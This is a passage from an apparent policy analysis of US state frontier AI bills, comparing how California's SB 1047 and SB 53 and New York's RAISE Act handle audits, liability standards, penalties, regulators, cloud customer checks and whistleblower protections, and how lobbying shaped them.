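Under each of the three clauses, the developer would have chosen and paid its auditor. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and with so few developers to work for, the pressure would be severe. Accounting, which the alliance held up as a model, had the same problem. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and set up a public board to inspect the firms. A frontier AI bill could address the problem on a small scale by banning other business between auditor and developer, limiting how many years one firm may serve, or letting the state assign auditors from an approved list and bill the developers. The accreditation in SB 1047's June 2024 version was a step in that direction.

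An audit's scope can also make it meaningless. A developer whose framework promises only to "consider" outside testing will pass every year, whatever it does, unless the auditor must also report on vagueness, as SB 53's auditors would have had to. An auditor could also find that a company "substantially" complied when it followed 40 routine commitments but broke the one on bioweapons. A bill could prevent this by requiring the auditor to report separately on each commitment that governs a release decision.

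Redaction is the other common way audit reports lose their content. Print A allowed developers to redact trade secrets, which it defined to include almost any business, technical or financial information that is valuable because it is secret, so a company could have published only headings and a signature. However, Print A let the state request a nearly complete copy. SB 53 had no such provision, and an attorney general who wanted more than the summary would have had to use general investigative powers. A drafter could go further and require the auditor, instead of the company, to certify that each redaction is necessary.

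Under the July version of SB 53, a company that knowingly skipped its audit would have faced a penalty of at most $100,000 if the violation created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. That may well have been less than the price of the audit.

Auditors also need to be free to report alarming findings. The July version of SB 53 would have barred developers from using contracts to stop firms that assess catastrophic risk from giving the attorney general evidence of such a risk. The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and committee staff noted that auditors and outside testers would no longer have them. A confidentiality agreement with the developer could then prevent an auditor from warning the state about a danger outside the terms of the audit.

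## Setting liability and penalties

Suppose an auditor shows that a developer has broken a frontier AI law. What happens next depends on clauses that people on both sides of the SB 1047 debate lumped together as "liability". They cover four separate matters:

- the standard of conduct, meaning what a company must do or avoid doing
- who may sue, which may be the state alone or injured people as well
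- enforcement before harm, meaning the power of a state attorney general to sue over a violation before anyone gets hurt
- the size of the penalty

A bill can set high maximum fines and still leave some violations mostly unpunished. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation was 100 times SB 53's. But under SB 1047's final text, a company that refused to publish its safety protocol would usually have owed no fine. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for the same refusal.

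### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The July 3, 2024 text of SB 1047, which LegiScan reproduces, required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined the phrase only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), instead required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model.

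Reasonable assurance depends on the result, while reasonable care depends on the developer's effort. A developer might spend six months testing whether its model helps people make pathogens, hire good biologists and find nothing, while its own staff still doubt that the filters would stop a determined expert. That developer has probably taken reasonable care, but it is much less clear that it has reasonable assurance. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change on similar grounds, saying that models can behave in unexpected ways, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

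The March 2024 version was more lenient about honest mistakes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer that wrongly concluded in good faith that its model lacked dangerous capabilities still counted as compliant. It had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. The July text had no such protection. A drafter worried that a release ban would punish careful companies for honest errors could adapt the March clause.

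The final text listed considerations for judging reasonable care, but made them only "relevant but not conclusive". One was how a company's protocol compared with those of other companies. This comparison would have raised the standard as the best companies improved, but it would have helped the state little if every company wrote a weak protocol.

### Whether ordinary tort law already applied

Wiener's main reply to critics was that the bill added little to the liability developers already faced. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Anyone hurt by a carelessly released model could in principle sue under that rule, but only the attorney general could sue for violations of SB 1047's safety duties. Wiener also said he had rejected proposals to let members of the public sue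 under the bill. The July 3 text would have let the state's Labor Commissioner enforce the whistleblower rules in court, but the final text did not.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, disputed Wiener's claim in an August 2 letter to him. It argued that contracts with users govern most software, and that courts generally do not let a party to a contract sue in negligence for purely financial losses. That rule exists, but it has little bearing on the disasters in the bill. People who die in a biological attack have no contract with the company whose model helped the attacker, and their losses are not merely financial. The firm argued more convincingly that tort law has no equivalent of fines based on training costs or court orders to shut down a model. Judging by the texts, SB 1047 drew on an existing duty of care and gave the state new ways to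 enforce it.

It was also unclear how far the existing duty went when a criminal misused a model. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude AI models, discussed this in a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It argued that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist planned an attack on a laptop, because the maker cannot prevent such misuse. But AI developers can train models to refuse to take part in destructive acts, so Anthropic thought they had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. It described the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law" on this point, and by saying "strengthening" it conceded more than Wiener did.

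ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator and its allies also objected to this duty, arguing that developers should not be liable for other people's misuse. A letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) predicted that companies would stop releasing open-source models in response. The causation test in the final text limited this problem but did not remove it, because an openly released model can materially enable harm that the company can no longer prevent.

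### Enforcement before harm

The August amendments changed when the state could go to court and what it had to prove. The table compares the July 3 text, the requests in Anthropic's letter and the final text.

| | July 3 text | Anthropic's request, July 23 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | State should not prescribe or enforce the contents | Reasonable care |
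| Quality of the protocol as evidence | Only in jury instructions that a state agency would propose | A factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | A factor in judging reasonable care at any time |
| Fines on developers | For any violation | Before harm, only for a protocol the company failed to write, publish or follow; for false statements about it; or for imminent catastrophic risk | Only for violations that cause harm or pose an imminent risk |
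| Injunctions | Only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk | Same limits as for fines | No condition in the text |
| Deletion of model weights | Named as a remedy | Replace with deleting all but a few highly secured copies | Not named |
| Perjury | Applied to certifications | Remove | Removed |
| Maximum fine, as a share of training compute cost | 10%, then 30% | No request | 10%, then 30% |

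In effect, the amendments moved the harm condition from injunctions to fines, which narrowed the attorney general's power to fine companies before harm but widened the power to seek injunctions. In July, the attorney general could fine a company for any violation but could ask a court to stop a model only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. Under the final text, the attorney general could seek an injunction for any violation but could fine a company only if one of those conditions was met.

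SB 1047's final text allowed fines against developers in fewer cases than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that failed to publish its protocol or lied about it, even if nobody had been hurt. The final text allowed fines only if the violation itself caused harm or an imminent threat, which failing to publish a document rarely does. The attorney general could still have obtained an order to publish. Cloud companies and auditors could have been fined even if their violations caused no harm, up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations.

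The harm condition was otherwise fairly easy to meet, because it required only ordinary harm, not critical harm. One injury, a theft or some property damage was enough. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might have qualified, although the attorney general would still have needed to prove that OpenAI had violated the bill and that the violation caused the break-in. Anthropic had wanted a catastrophic event to trigger liability.

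Anthropic did not get the change it wanted on injunctions. Its August 21 letter to Newsom complained that the attorney general could still enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm, which it called "a vector for overreach" (Anthropic, 2024). Calvin considered the risk small because California law already sets a high bar for injunctions. Both could be right, since the attorney general could have asked for an order over any violation, but a judge would probably have refused to halt a product over a late filing. Judges may be more willing, though, to grant an injunction when a statute expressly authorizes a public prosecutor to seek one.

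The disagreement over enforcement before harm is about whether a state can know in advance which precautions work. Anthropic argued in its July letter that states cannot yet know this. Senior staff had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, but the policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that rules written by an agency with less experience might be wrong. It proposed instead that companies choose their own precautions and be liable if poor ones contributed to a catastrophe. It suggested that even people who doubted the danger could accept this, since they could skip the precautions at their own risk.

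The case for acting earlier is that some harms are too large to pay for afterwards. A company with $500 million in revenue and few other assets could not compensate the victims of a $5 billion disaster, so the prospect of owing the last $4 billion would give it little extra reason to be careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Anthropic's August letter suggested regulating insurance as one way to strengthen incentives. Requiring companies to carry insurance would also help when they cannot pay for the harm themselves.

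### The perjury clause

The July 3 text required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury, which made a knowingly false statement a crime. The officer also had to file a certification within 30 days of a model's release. The certification had to describe the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause.

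Wiener's side replied to critics that only someone who intentionally lied to the government would be prosecuted. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that this was generally right but argued that the statements were too imprecise to swear to. An officer would have to decide which remote dangers to mention and how large to make them sound, and might fear prosecution for leaving one out. Lawyers would then advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. This last objection is persuasive even if no prosecutor would ever charge an officer for an honest judgment. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* objected more broadly that criminal and civil liability were incompatible with the way developers share open-source software.

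In August, the certification became a "statement of compliance" sent to the attorney general. The same officers had to sign it and its content was much the same, but the bill no longer created any criminal liability. As Calvin noted, existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied.

Several opponents had asked for this change, so it can't be credited to any one of them. Anthropic listed it among its minor requests. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported Wiener's statement that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, and thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* credited the company with many of them. Anthropic told Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between its proposal and the original bill. This is good evidence that Anthropic's letter influenced the August amendments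 as a whole, but weaker evidence that it influenced individual clauses. For example, before Anthropic wrote its letter, the bill's plan for jury instructions already included the idea of judging a developer by the quality of its protocol.

### The "strict liability" label

Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to show a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care or a release that carried an unreasonable risk. A law firm nonetheless called this strict liability, a label that Gluck also misapplied to New York's release ban. A strict liability law would make a developer pay if its model helped an attacker kill 200 people, even if the developer had taken the best precautions available. Wiener said in 2024 that he had considered automatic liability for damage and rejected it.

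Three features of the bill may explain the confusion. The release ban did not mention reasonable care. Some duties were absolute, so a company without a working shutdown procedure would have been in violation however hard it had tried to build one. Such duties, like the duty to file a tax return, do not make a company liable for every accident. The bill also imposed "joint and several liability" on some affiliated companies, which would have let the state collect the full amount from any one of them, but only after a violation was proven.

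The RAISE Act came a little closer to strict liability. Print A, in the New York State Senate's copy, required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" without mentioning reasonable care. A company whose safeguards had failed would have had to argue that they were appropriate or that the remaining risk was reasonable. In California, it could also have pointed to the care it took in choosing them. But like the release ban, this duty depended on whether the risk was unreasonable, so it was not strict liability either. A drafter who wants to avoid a dispute over strict liability can write "take reasonable care" into both the safeguards duty and the ban. One who wants strict liability has to say expressly that developers are liable for critical harm regardless of the care they took, which none of these bills did.

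### Penalties for a model with $1 billion of training compute

SB 1047 based its fines on the cost of the model. In March 2024, the bill used the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. By July, it used the cost of the computing power for training, at average cloud prices when the model was trained. A company that spent $600 million training a model on its own chips could therefore have faced a fine calculated on $1 billion, if renting the same computing power would have cost that much.

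The table gives the maximum penalty for a developer that has trained one model with $1 billion of compute. The last column compares that penalty with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in the two enacted laws. The other texts had no revenue test, so for them the comparison only shows scale.

| Text | First violation | Later violations | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
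| SB 1047, final (10%, then 30%) | $100 million | $300 million | 20%, then 60% |
| RAISE Act, original (5%, then 15%) | $50 million | $150 million | 10%, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, prints A and B | $10 million | $30 million | 2%, then 6% |
| Amended RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% |

New York's fixed amounts of $10 million and $30 million equal what California's formula would have given for a $100 million model, the cheapest model trained from scratch that SB 1047 covered. California's maximum fines were percentages of training cost, so they would have been higher for models that cost more to train. If computing got cheaper, they would have been lower for later models trained with the same number of operations. Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047's penalties "massive", but Anthropic's detailed list of requests did not include changing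 the percentages, which stayed in every version of the bill.

A large frontier developer at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is less than one day of that revenue, and the amended RAISE Act's maximum for a repeat violation is about two days' worth. If following its own framework would cost that developer $5 million, paying the fine would be cheaper unless the state proved several violations. The attorney general would need to prove 100 violations of SB 53 to reach SB 1047's maximum for a single violation.

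The total penalty therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 has no rule for this. If a company runs a model for 30 days without a safeguard it promised in its framework, it might have committed one violation or 30. New York's pending S10731 would avoid the question by setting penalties per day. A drafter who can't get a higher cap could ask for daily penalties instead.

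At one stage SB 53 had no set cap, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as letting the attorney general seek "an unspecified civil penalty". New York cut its maximum penalties tenfold between print B and the amended text, so the cut was part of the agreement between Hochul and the sponsors. The new maximum is California's figure for a first violation and three times that for a repeat. This looks like a compromise between SB 53 and print B, although the texts don't show who proposed it.

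SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, which could have exceeded the fines. After a disaster that destroyed $2 billion of property, the damages could have been 20 times the maximum fine for a first violation. Print A of the RAISE Act would have let the attorney general seek only court orders, fines, and penalties for retaliation of up to $10,000 per employee, paid to the employee. Victims in New York would have had to sue for damages themselves.

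### Waivers and companies set up to avoid liability

Print A had two clauses to stop developers from escaping these payments, both nearly identical to clauses in SB 1047. The first voided any contract term that waived liability under the act or shifted it to others in exchange for access to a developer's products. Without it, a company could use its terms of service to make business customers reimburse it for any penalty connected with their use of the model.

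Print A's clause on corporate structure covered companies that put a risky activity into a subsidiary with no assets. If a parent company trained a model through such a subsidiary, the state might win $10 million against a firm that could not pay. The clause required courts to disregard the separation and make the affiliated companies pay if the state showed that they had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the arrangement would frustrate recovery. An ordinary subsidiary created for tax or management reasons would not have met that test.

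Neither clause is in force, and the enacted laws have no equivalent. Their revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. But that rule does not make the parent pay the subsidiary's fine.

Few companies would set up a shell to avoid a penalty capped at $1 million, so cutting the corporate clause makes little practical difference for now. It would matter if a later bill raised the penalties or added damages, and the drafter of such a bill should take both clauses from print A or SB 1047.

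### What companies can still be sued for

The enacted laws still let the state act before anyone is harmed, mainly over disclosure failures and broken commitments. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement or violates its own framework. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's clause on injunctions against developers.

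SB 53's rule on false statements is in one respect stricter than the rule in print A, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act. Print A prohibited only statements or omissions that a developer knew to be false or materially misleading. SB 53 excuses a materially false statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith. A company that carelessly publishes wrong test results could therefore violate SB 53 but not print A.

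These rules closely resemble part of what Anthropic proposed in a July 2024 letter. Under that proposal, companies would publish a protocol of their own design, the state would enforce honesty and publication before any harm, and a developer whose inadequate protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. Anthropic called the liability element the core of the proposal. In August it warned that, with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 contains the other two elements but not the liability element. Anthropic endorsed it anyway, praising its disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

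Ordinary negligence law still fills part of that gap. Neither enacted law gives developers immunity, so victims of a disaster can sue and use a company's published framework as evidence. If the company had promised to test for pathogen risks and then ignored that promise, the framework would damage its case with a jury. A framework that promised very little would help victims much less, because they would need experts to prove what a careful developer would have done.

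A drafter could restore Anthropic's third element without creating a new agency or any new power to act before harm occurs. One sentence could require courts in catastrophic harm suits to consider the quality of the developer's framework and how faithfully the company followed it. SB 1047's list of considerations contains suitable wording, including the comparison with other developers' protocols. A drafter may want to add recognized technical standards to that list in case the whole industry's protocols are weak.

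## Giving the rules a regulator, cloud checks and whistleblowers

Attorneys general can sue only over violations they know about. SB 1047 would have helped uncover them with a specialised state agency, identity checks on customers who rented huge amounts of computing power, and protection for employees who reported dangers. Wiener dropped the agency before the final vote and did not revive the identity checks in SB 53, but he kept the employee protection. In New York, the legislature cut employee protection from the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the later agreement with Hochul added a state office that can write its own rules.

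### SB 1047's Frontier Model Division

As of June 2024, SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division within California's Government Operations Agency. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed, developers would have sent the Division their safety protocols and yearly certifications of compliance, and reported safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The Division would have reviewed the certifications, advised the attorney general on possible violations, published anonymized safety reports and issued guidance on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency. Developers would have paid fees to fund this work.

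The Division's most important power was to update, by regulation, the amount of computing that brought a model under the bill. If better methods had let developers reach the same abilities with a tenth of the operations, the Division could have lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 without a new law. It could not change the $100 million cost condition.

A five-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the Division. The governor would have appointed one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the legislature's leaders would have chosen the other two.

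Wiener removed the Division in August 2024. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsoring groups, attributed the change to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead", but did not name them. Anthropic had warned in a July letter that an inexperienced agency might write bad rules. That warning is consistent with the change but doesn't show that Anthropic caused it.

According to Calvin, the Government Operations Agency itself took over the Division's three most important tasks, which were updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The auditor rules became binding, whereas the Division would only have issued guidance. The Board grew to nine members, with more expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Wiener also set the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning in the bill itself, so that no agency could change it.

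Developers would now have sent their filings to the attorney general and published redacted copies. The public would have seen more than under the June version, but the state would have had no specialist staff to read the filings. The attorney general's office could have asked for unredacted protocols but would have had to find its own experts to judge them.

| Text | Who receives developers' filings | What an agency may decide by rule |
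|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Frontier Model Division | Computing thresholds; accreditation of auditors |
| SB 1047, final | Attorney general | Computing threshold; rules for auditors |
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | No broad power; the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature |
| Amended RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Rules to implement the act |

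### Identity checks on cloud customers

SB 1047 also included what the committee called "know your customer" rules, after the checks that banks run on account holders. When a customer used enough computing to train a frontier model, the operator of a large computing cluster had to obtain the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and record the internet addresses and times of access. The operator had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state on request.

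The checks would have helped the state find developers that did not come forward. If a little-known company had trained a frontier model on rented machines and never published a protocol, the cloud company would have had a record of who rented the machines and why. Without that record, the attorney general might have learned of the model only when it caused trouble. A customer could have tried to avoid the checks by splitting its training between providers, since the trigger depended on how much computing it used with each one.

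There is little evidence about who opposed the identity checks. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed the bill as a whole, not necessarily this part. The complaint that changed the bill's rules for cloud companies was about prices. An earlier version of SB 1047 would have required cluster operators and developers that sold access to frontier models to publish uniform price schedules. Calvin says that Wiener removed this requirement after start-ups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. The checks stayed in the final text.

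SB 53 did not revive the cloud checks. All the duties in Gluck's comparison of SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on developers, so a cloud company has no duty under either law to ask what a customer is training. The omission fits SB 53's narrower scope, but it is not evidence that anyone asked Wiener to leave the checks out.

### Whistleblower protection in California

The committee's June 2024 analysis opened with a passage from an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies argued that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". SB 1047 would have barred developers from preventing employees from reporting violations to the attorney general, and from retaliating against those who did. The August amendments let contractors use the developer's internal reporting process instead of setting up their own.

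SB 53 began as a whistleblower bill and gained most of its publishing and reporting duties later. The enacted law forbids policies and contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to the authorities or punish them for it. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In a retaliation case, the burden of proof is on the developer.

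The main limit is that "covered employee" means only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the company's biosecurity team qualifies, but a sales engineer who discovers that a customer's copy of the model has no safeguards probably does not, and would have to rely on general labour law. The September 2025 amendments removed contractors. Gluck's commentary refers to "employees or contractors", but the definition she gives covers only employees.

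### Why New York's clause disappeared

Print A of the RAISE Act had a whistleblower clause that was stronger in some respects. In the New York State Senate's copy, § 1422 protected employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers, provided the contractors and advisers worked on the risk of critical harm. They could all go to the developer or the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". The protection applied even if the company was complying with the law, so it would have covered warnings about dangers that no statute addressed. Employees could also ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation, and companies had to post a notice of these rights at work.

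The legislature removed the clause in print B, along with the outside audit, so Hochul did not cut it in December.

Existing labour law may explain the cut, but the bill texts give no reason for it. New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, already protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A sponsor under pressure to shorten the bill could reasonably have called § 1422 redundant. Print A provided that § 1422 did not diminish employees' rights under other laws, so its drafters at least knew that the protections might overlap. Confirming that redundancy was the reason would require a statement from Bores or Gounardes, or one made in the floor debate.

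The overlap is incomplete because an employee who warns that a model might help someone make a pathogen would have to argue under section 740 that the danger is "specific", which is hard before anyone has tried to misuse the model. SB 53 has the same problem because its test is almost the same. Print A's wording fitted such a warning better because it was based on risk.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause for employees, but it preserves rights under existing law. Anyone, including an employee, may report a critical safety incident to the new office, which must review developers' reports and may review the public's. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James's office also publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers, as Spangler reported. Employees can send warnings through either channel, but neither adds protection against being fired for doing so. Drafters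 could restore that protection by starting from print A's § 1422 and replacing "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk," the term the amended act uses.

### New York's office, fees and daily penalty

The chapter amendment created an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The state has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The office may share the incident reports and risk summaries it receives with other agencies, and its yearly reports start in 2028. It can also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

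Large frontier developers must register by filing the disclosure statement described earlier. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

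These companies also pay for the office, in "pro rata shares". The Russian-language report *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, from Finance.ua, gives the state budget for implementing the act as $10.4 million. If ten companies split that equally, each would pay about $1 million, roughly the maximum fine for a first violation. The act does not specify whether shares are equal or depend on something like revenue, so the department will have to decide.

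A company that does not file, or files false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about a minute. However, this penalty is added to any others under the act, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to transmit a required document, which arguably includes a disclosure statement.

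The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the chapter amendment, has drafting errors that another state should not copy. The duty to register applies to developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part" in New York, but the daily penalty applies to a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define, and only to activity "in part" in the state. The codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* repeats the wording. A court would probably disregard the errors, but a company contesting a penalty could exploit them. Gluck's chart lists injunctions among the attorney general's remedies, but § 1427 of S. 8828 provides only for civil penalties.

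### The office's start in autumn 2026

On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director in charge of carrying out the RAISE Act. Gilman is a former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Department staff with experience in technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the act, and more full-time staff were due in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

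The registration portal has since opened, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect. The Paypers reports that the state may act against companies that do not register, though a spokesperson would not say how. On November 17, the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *2027 Requirements and Compliance Guide*.

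Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. This could give the state some of the technical knowledge that California's Division would have had, but it does not replace the audit that was cut, because the act's transparency and reporting sections do not require developers to hire the centre or give it access to a model.

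### What the office could restore by rule

Davis Wright Tremaine says the office has broad power to make rules implementing the act "as needed", and contrasts this with California, whose agency has no such general power. Whether the office could use this power to bring back a binding provision depends mostly on what the act leaves for it to implement.

A rule recreating the release ban would almost certainly fail in court. The chapter amendment that created the office also repealed the article containing the ban. New York's highest court struck down a health agency's limits on indoor smoking in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on such limits and the agency had made the policy choice itself. A company challenging a new release ban would have a stronger argument, because the legislature had voted to remove one. It could also cite the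 New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary*, which describes the office's job as overseeing developers' "transparency and reporting".

Under § 1427, as under SB 53, the attorney general can seek fines from a large developer only for disclosure failures, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework. If the office required every company to build a shutdown switch, and the rule survived a challenge, the attorney general could not seek a fine under § 1427 from a company that ignored it unless the company had promised a switch in its framework.

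The office has much more room to decide what companies must disclose. The framework has to describe "in detail" how a company responds to incidents, so a rule could require it to state whether the company can shut down its models, how long a shutdown takes and who gives the order. A similar rule could make companies disclose how much time and access outside evaluators had. Because companies must follow their own frameworks, more specific descriptions would give the attorney general more to enforce. A company could still comply, however, by accurately describing a weak shutdown plan.

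A rule could come closer to restoring incident reporting than any other duty that was cut. The act fixes the definition of a critical safety incident, so the office probably could not expand it to include thefts of model weights that cause no injury. But if Cooley is right that the office can add reporting requirements, the office could ask for a separate report on such thefts, which would restore part of what print B had required.

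The office probably cannot impose the cloud checks or the whistleblower clause, because the act places no duties on cloud companies and does not regulate how developers treat employees. Its power to require audits is also doubtful. Gounardes sought an audit requirement by statute in a May 2026 bill on third-party verification of compliance, reproduced in Smith Moses (2026). This is weak evidence that he did not expect the office to impose audits by rule.

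To let the office regulate conduct, a drafter would need to add a general duty for its rules to implement, such as a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic risk. The office could then specify which tests or safeguards satisfy that duty. This would also address much of Hochul's complaint about vagueness, because companies would have detailed rules to follow. The chapter amendment created the office but repealed the safety duties that its rules could have explained.

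## Getting a frontier AI bill signed in California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and many of the same companies and trade groups lobbied on both. The bargaining differed mainly in when Newsom made his views known. He set out his objections to SB 1047 only after the legislature had passed it. SB 53 followed a report he had commissioned, and his office helped negotiate the bill's final text.

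### Early positions on SB 1047

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of a business coalition on March 26, 2024, seven weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. The coalition objected to a rule that developers make a "positive safety determination" before training a model, and said the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. The Assembly privacy committee deleted that rule in June, but its amendments extended the bill's duties to every frontier model, and CalChamber stayed opposed.

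Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, Alice Friend, wrote to Assembly members and the governor's administration in June. According to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), she said the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. Meta told Wiener that the bill could make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Consumer Watchdog, which supported the bill, said such direct pressure from Google and Amazon was rare because they usually leave it to trade groups.

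At least one early change strengthened the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that Wiener widened the whistleblower protections on the privacy committee's advice, shortly after workers at Google and OpenAI published an open letter about their employers.

Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case against the bill of any venture investor. In its August 2 letter to Wiener, the firm claimed that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, so the bill's cost condition would not protect them. Its evidence was that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million, which is different from spending that much on computing for one model. But the firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

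It also argued that the bill would violate the US Constitution by burdening interstate trade far more than it benefited California. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, and the bill required no connection with California, so developers could escape it by moving away. New York later dealt with part of this problem by limiting its amended RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

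Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. In the letter, which is on the committee Democrats' site, she noted that members of Congress rarely intervene in state bills and explained that she had not expected this one to move quickly. On August 15, she and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom to oppose it. According to ArcaMax's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, they thought it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users do with their products.

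The bill's supporters included Nobel laureates, Hollywood actors and some AI developers, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written a year later. Two former US defence officials, Jack Shanahan and Andrew Weber, also endorsed the bill, according to a Wiener press release copied on Longterm Wiki. Researchers were divided. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) lists prominent AI researchers among the opponents. Transformer names one of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom Newsom later chose to help lead his expert group.

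### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener announced his largest set of changes on August 15, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, listed 19 of them and, for several, named the complaint the change was meant to address.

The changes to enforcement, described earlier, largely met Anthropic's requests. Other changes were aimed at start-ups and open-source developers. Wiener set the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and made clear that people who fine-tune a downloaded model are responsible only for the computing they use themselves, since they may not know how much earlier users had spent on it. He also moved CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, into the University of California system. Developers would record their tests before deployment instead of specifying them before training, because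 testing often changes along the way.

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Companies would have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could have faced fines.

On August 21, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely" outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. It thought companies like itself could manage compliance. It valued the rule that companies be honest about their safety protocols, because some had not adopted any and nothing prevented others from making misleading claims. It still disliked the identity checks on cloud customers, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the whistleblower rules, which it considered open to abuse. Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, saying they had paid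 too little attention until very late to the damage that burdensome or illogical rules could do.

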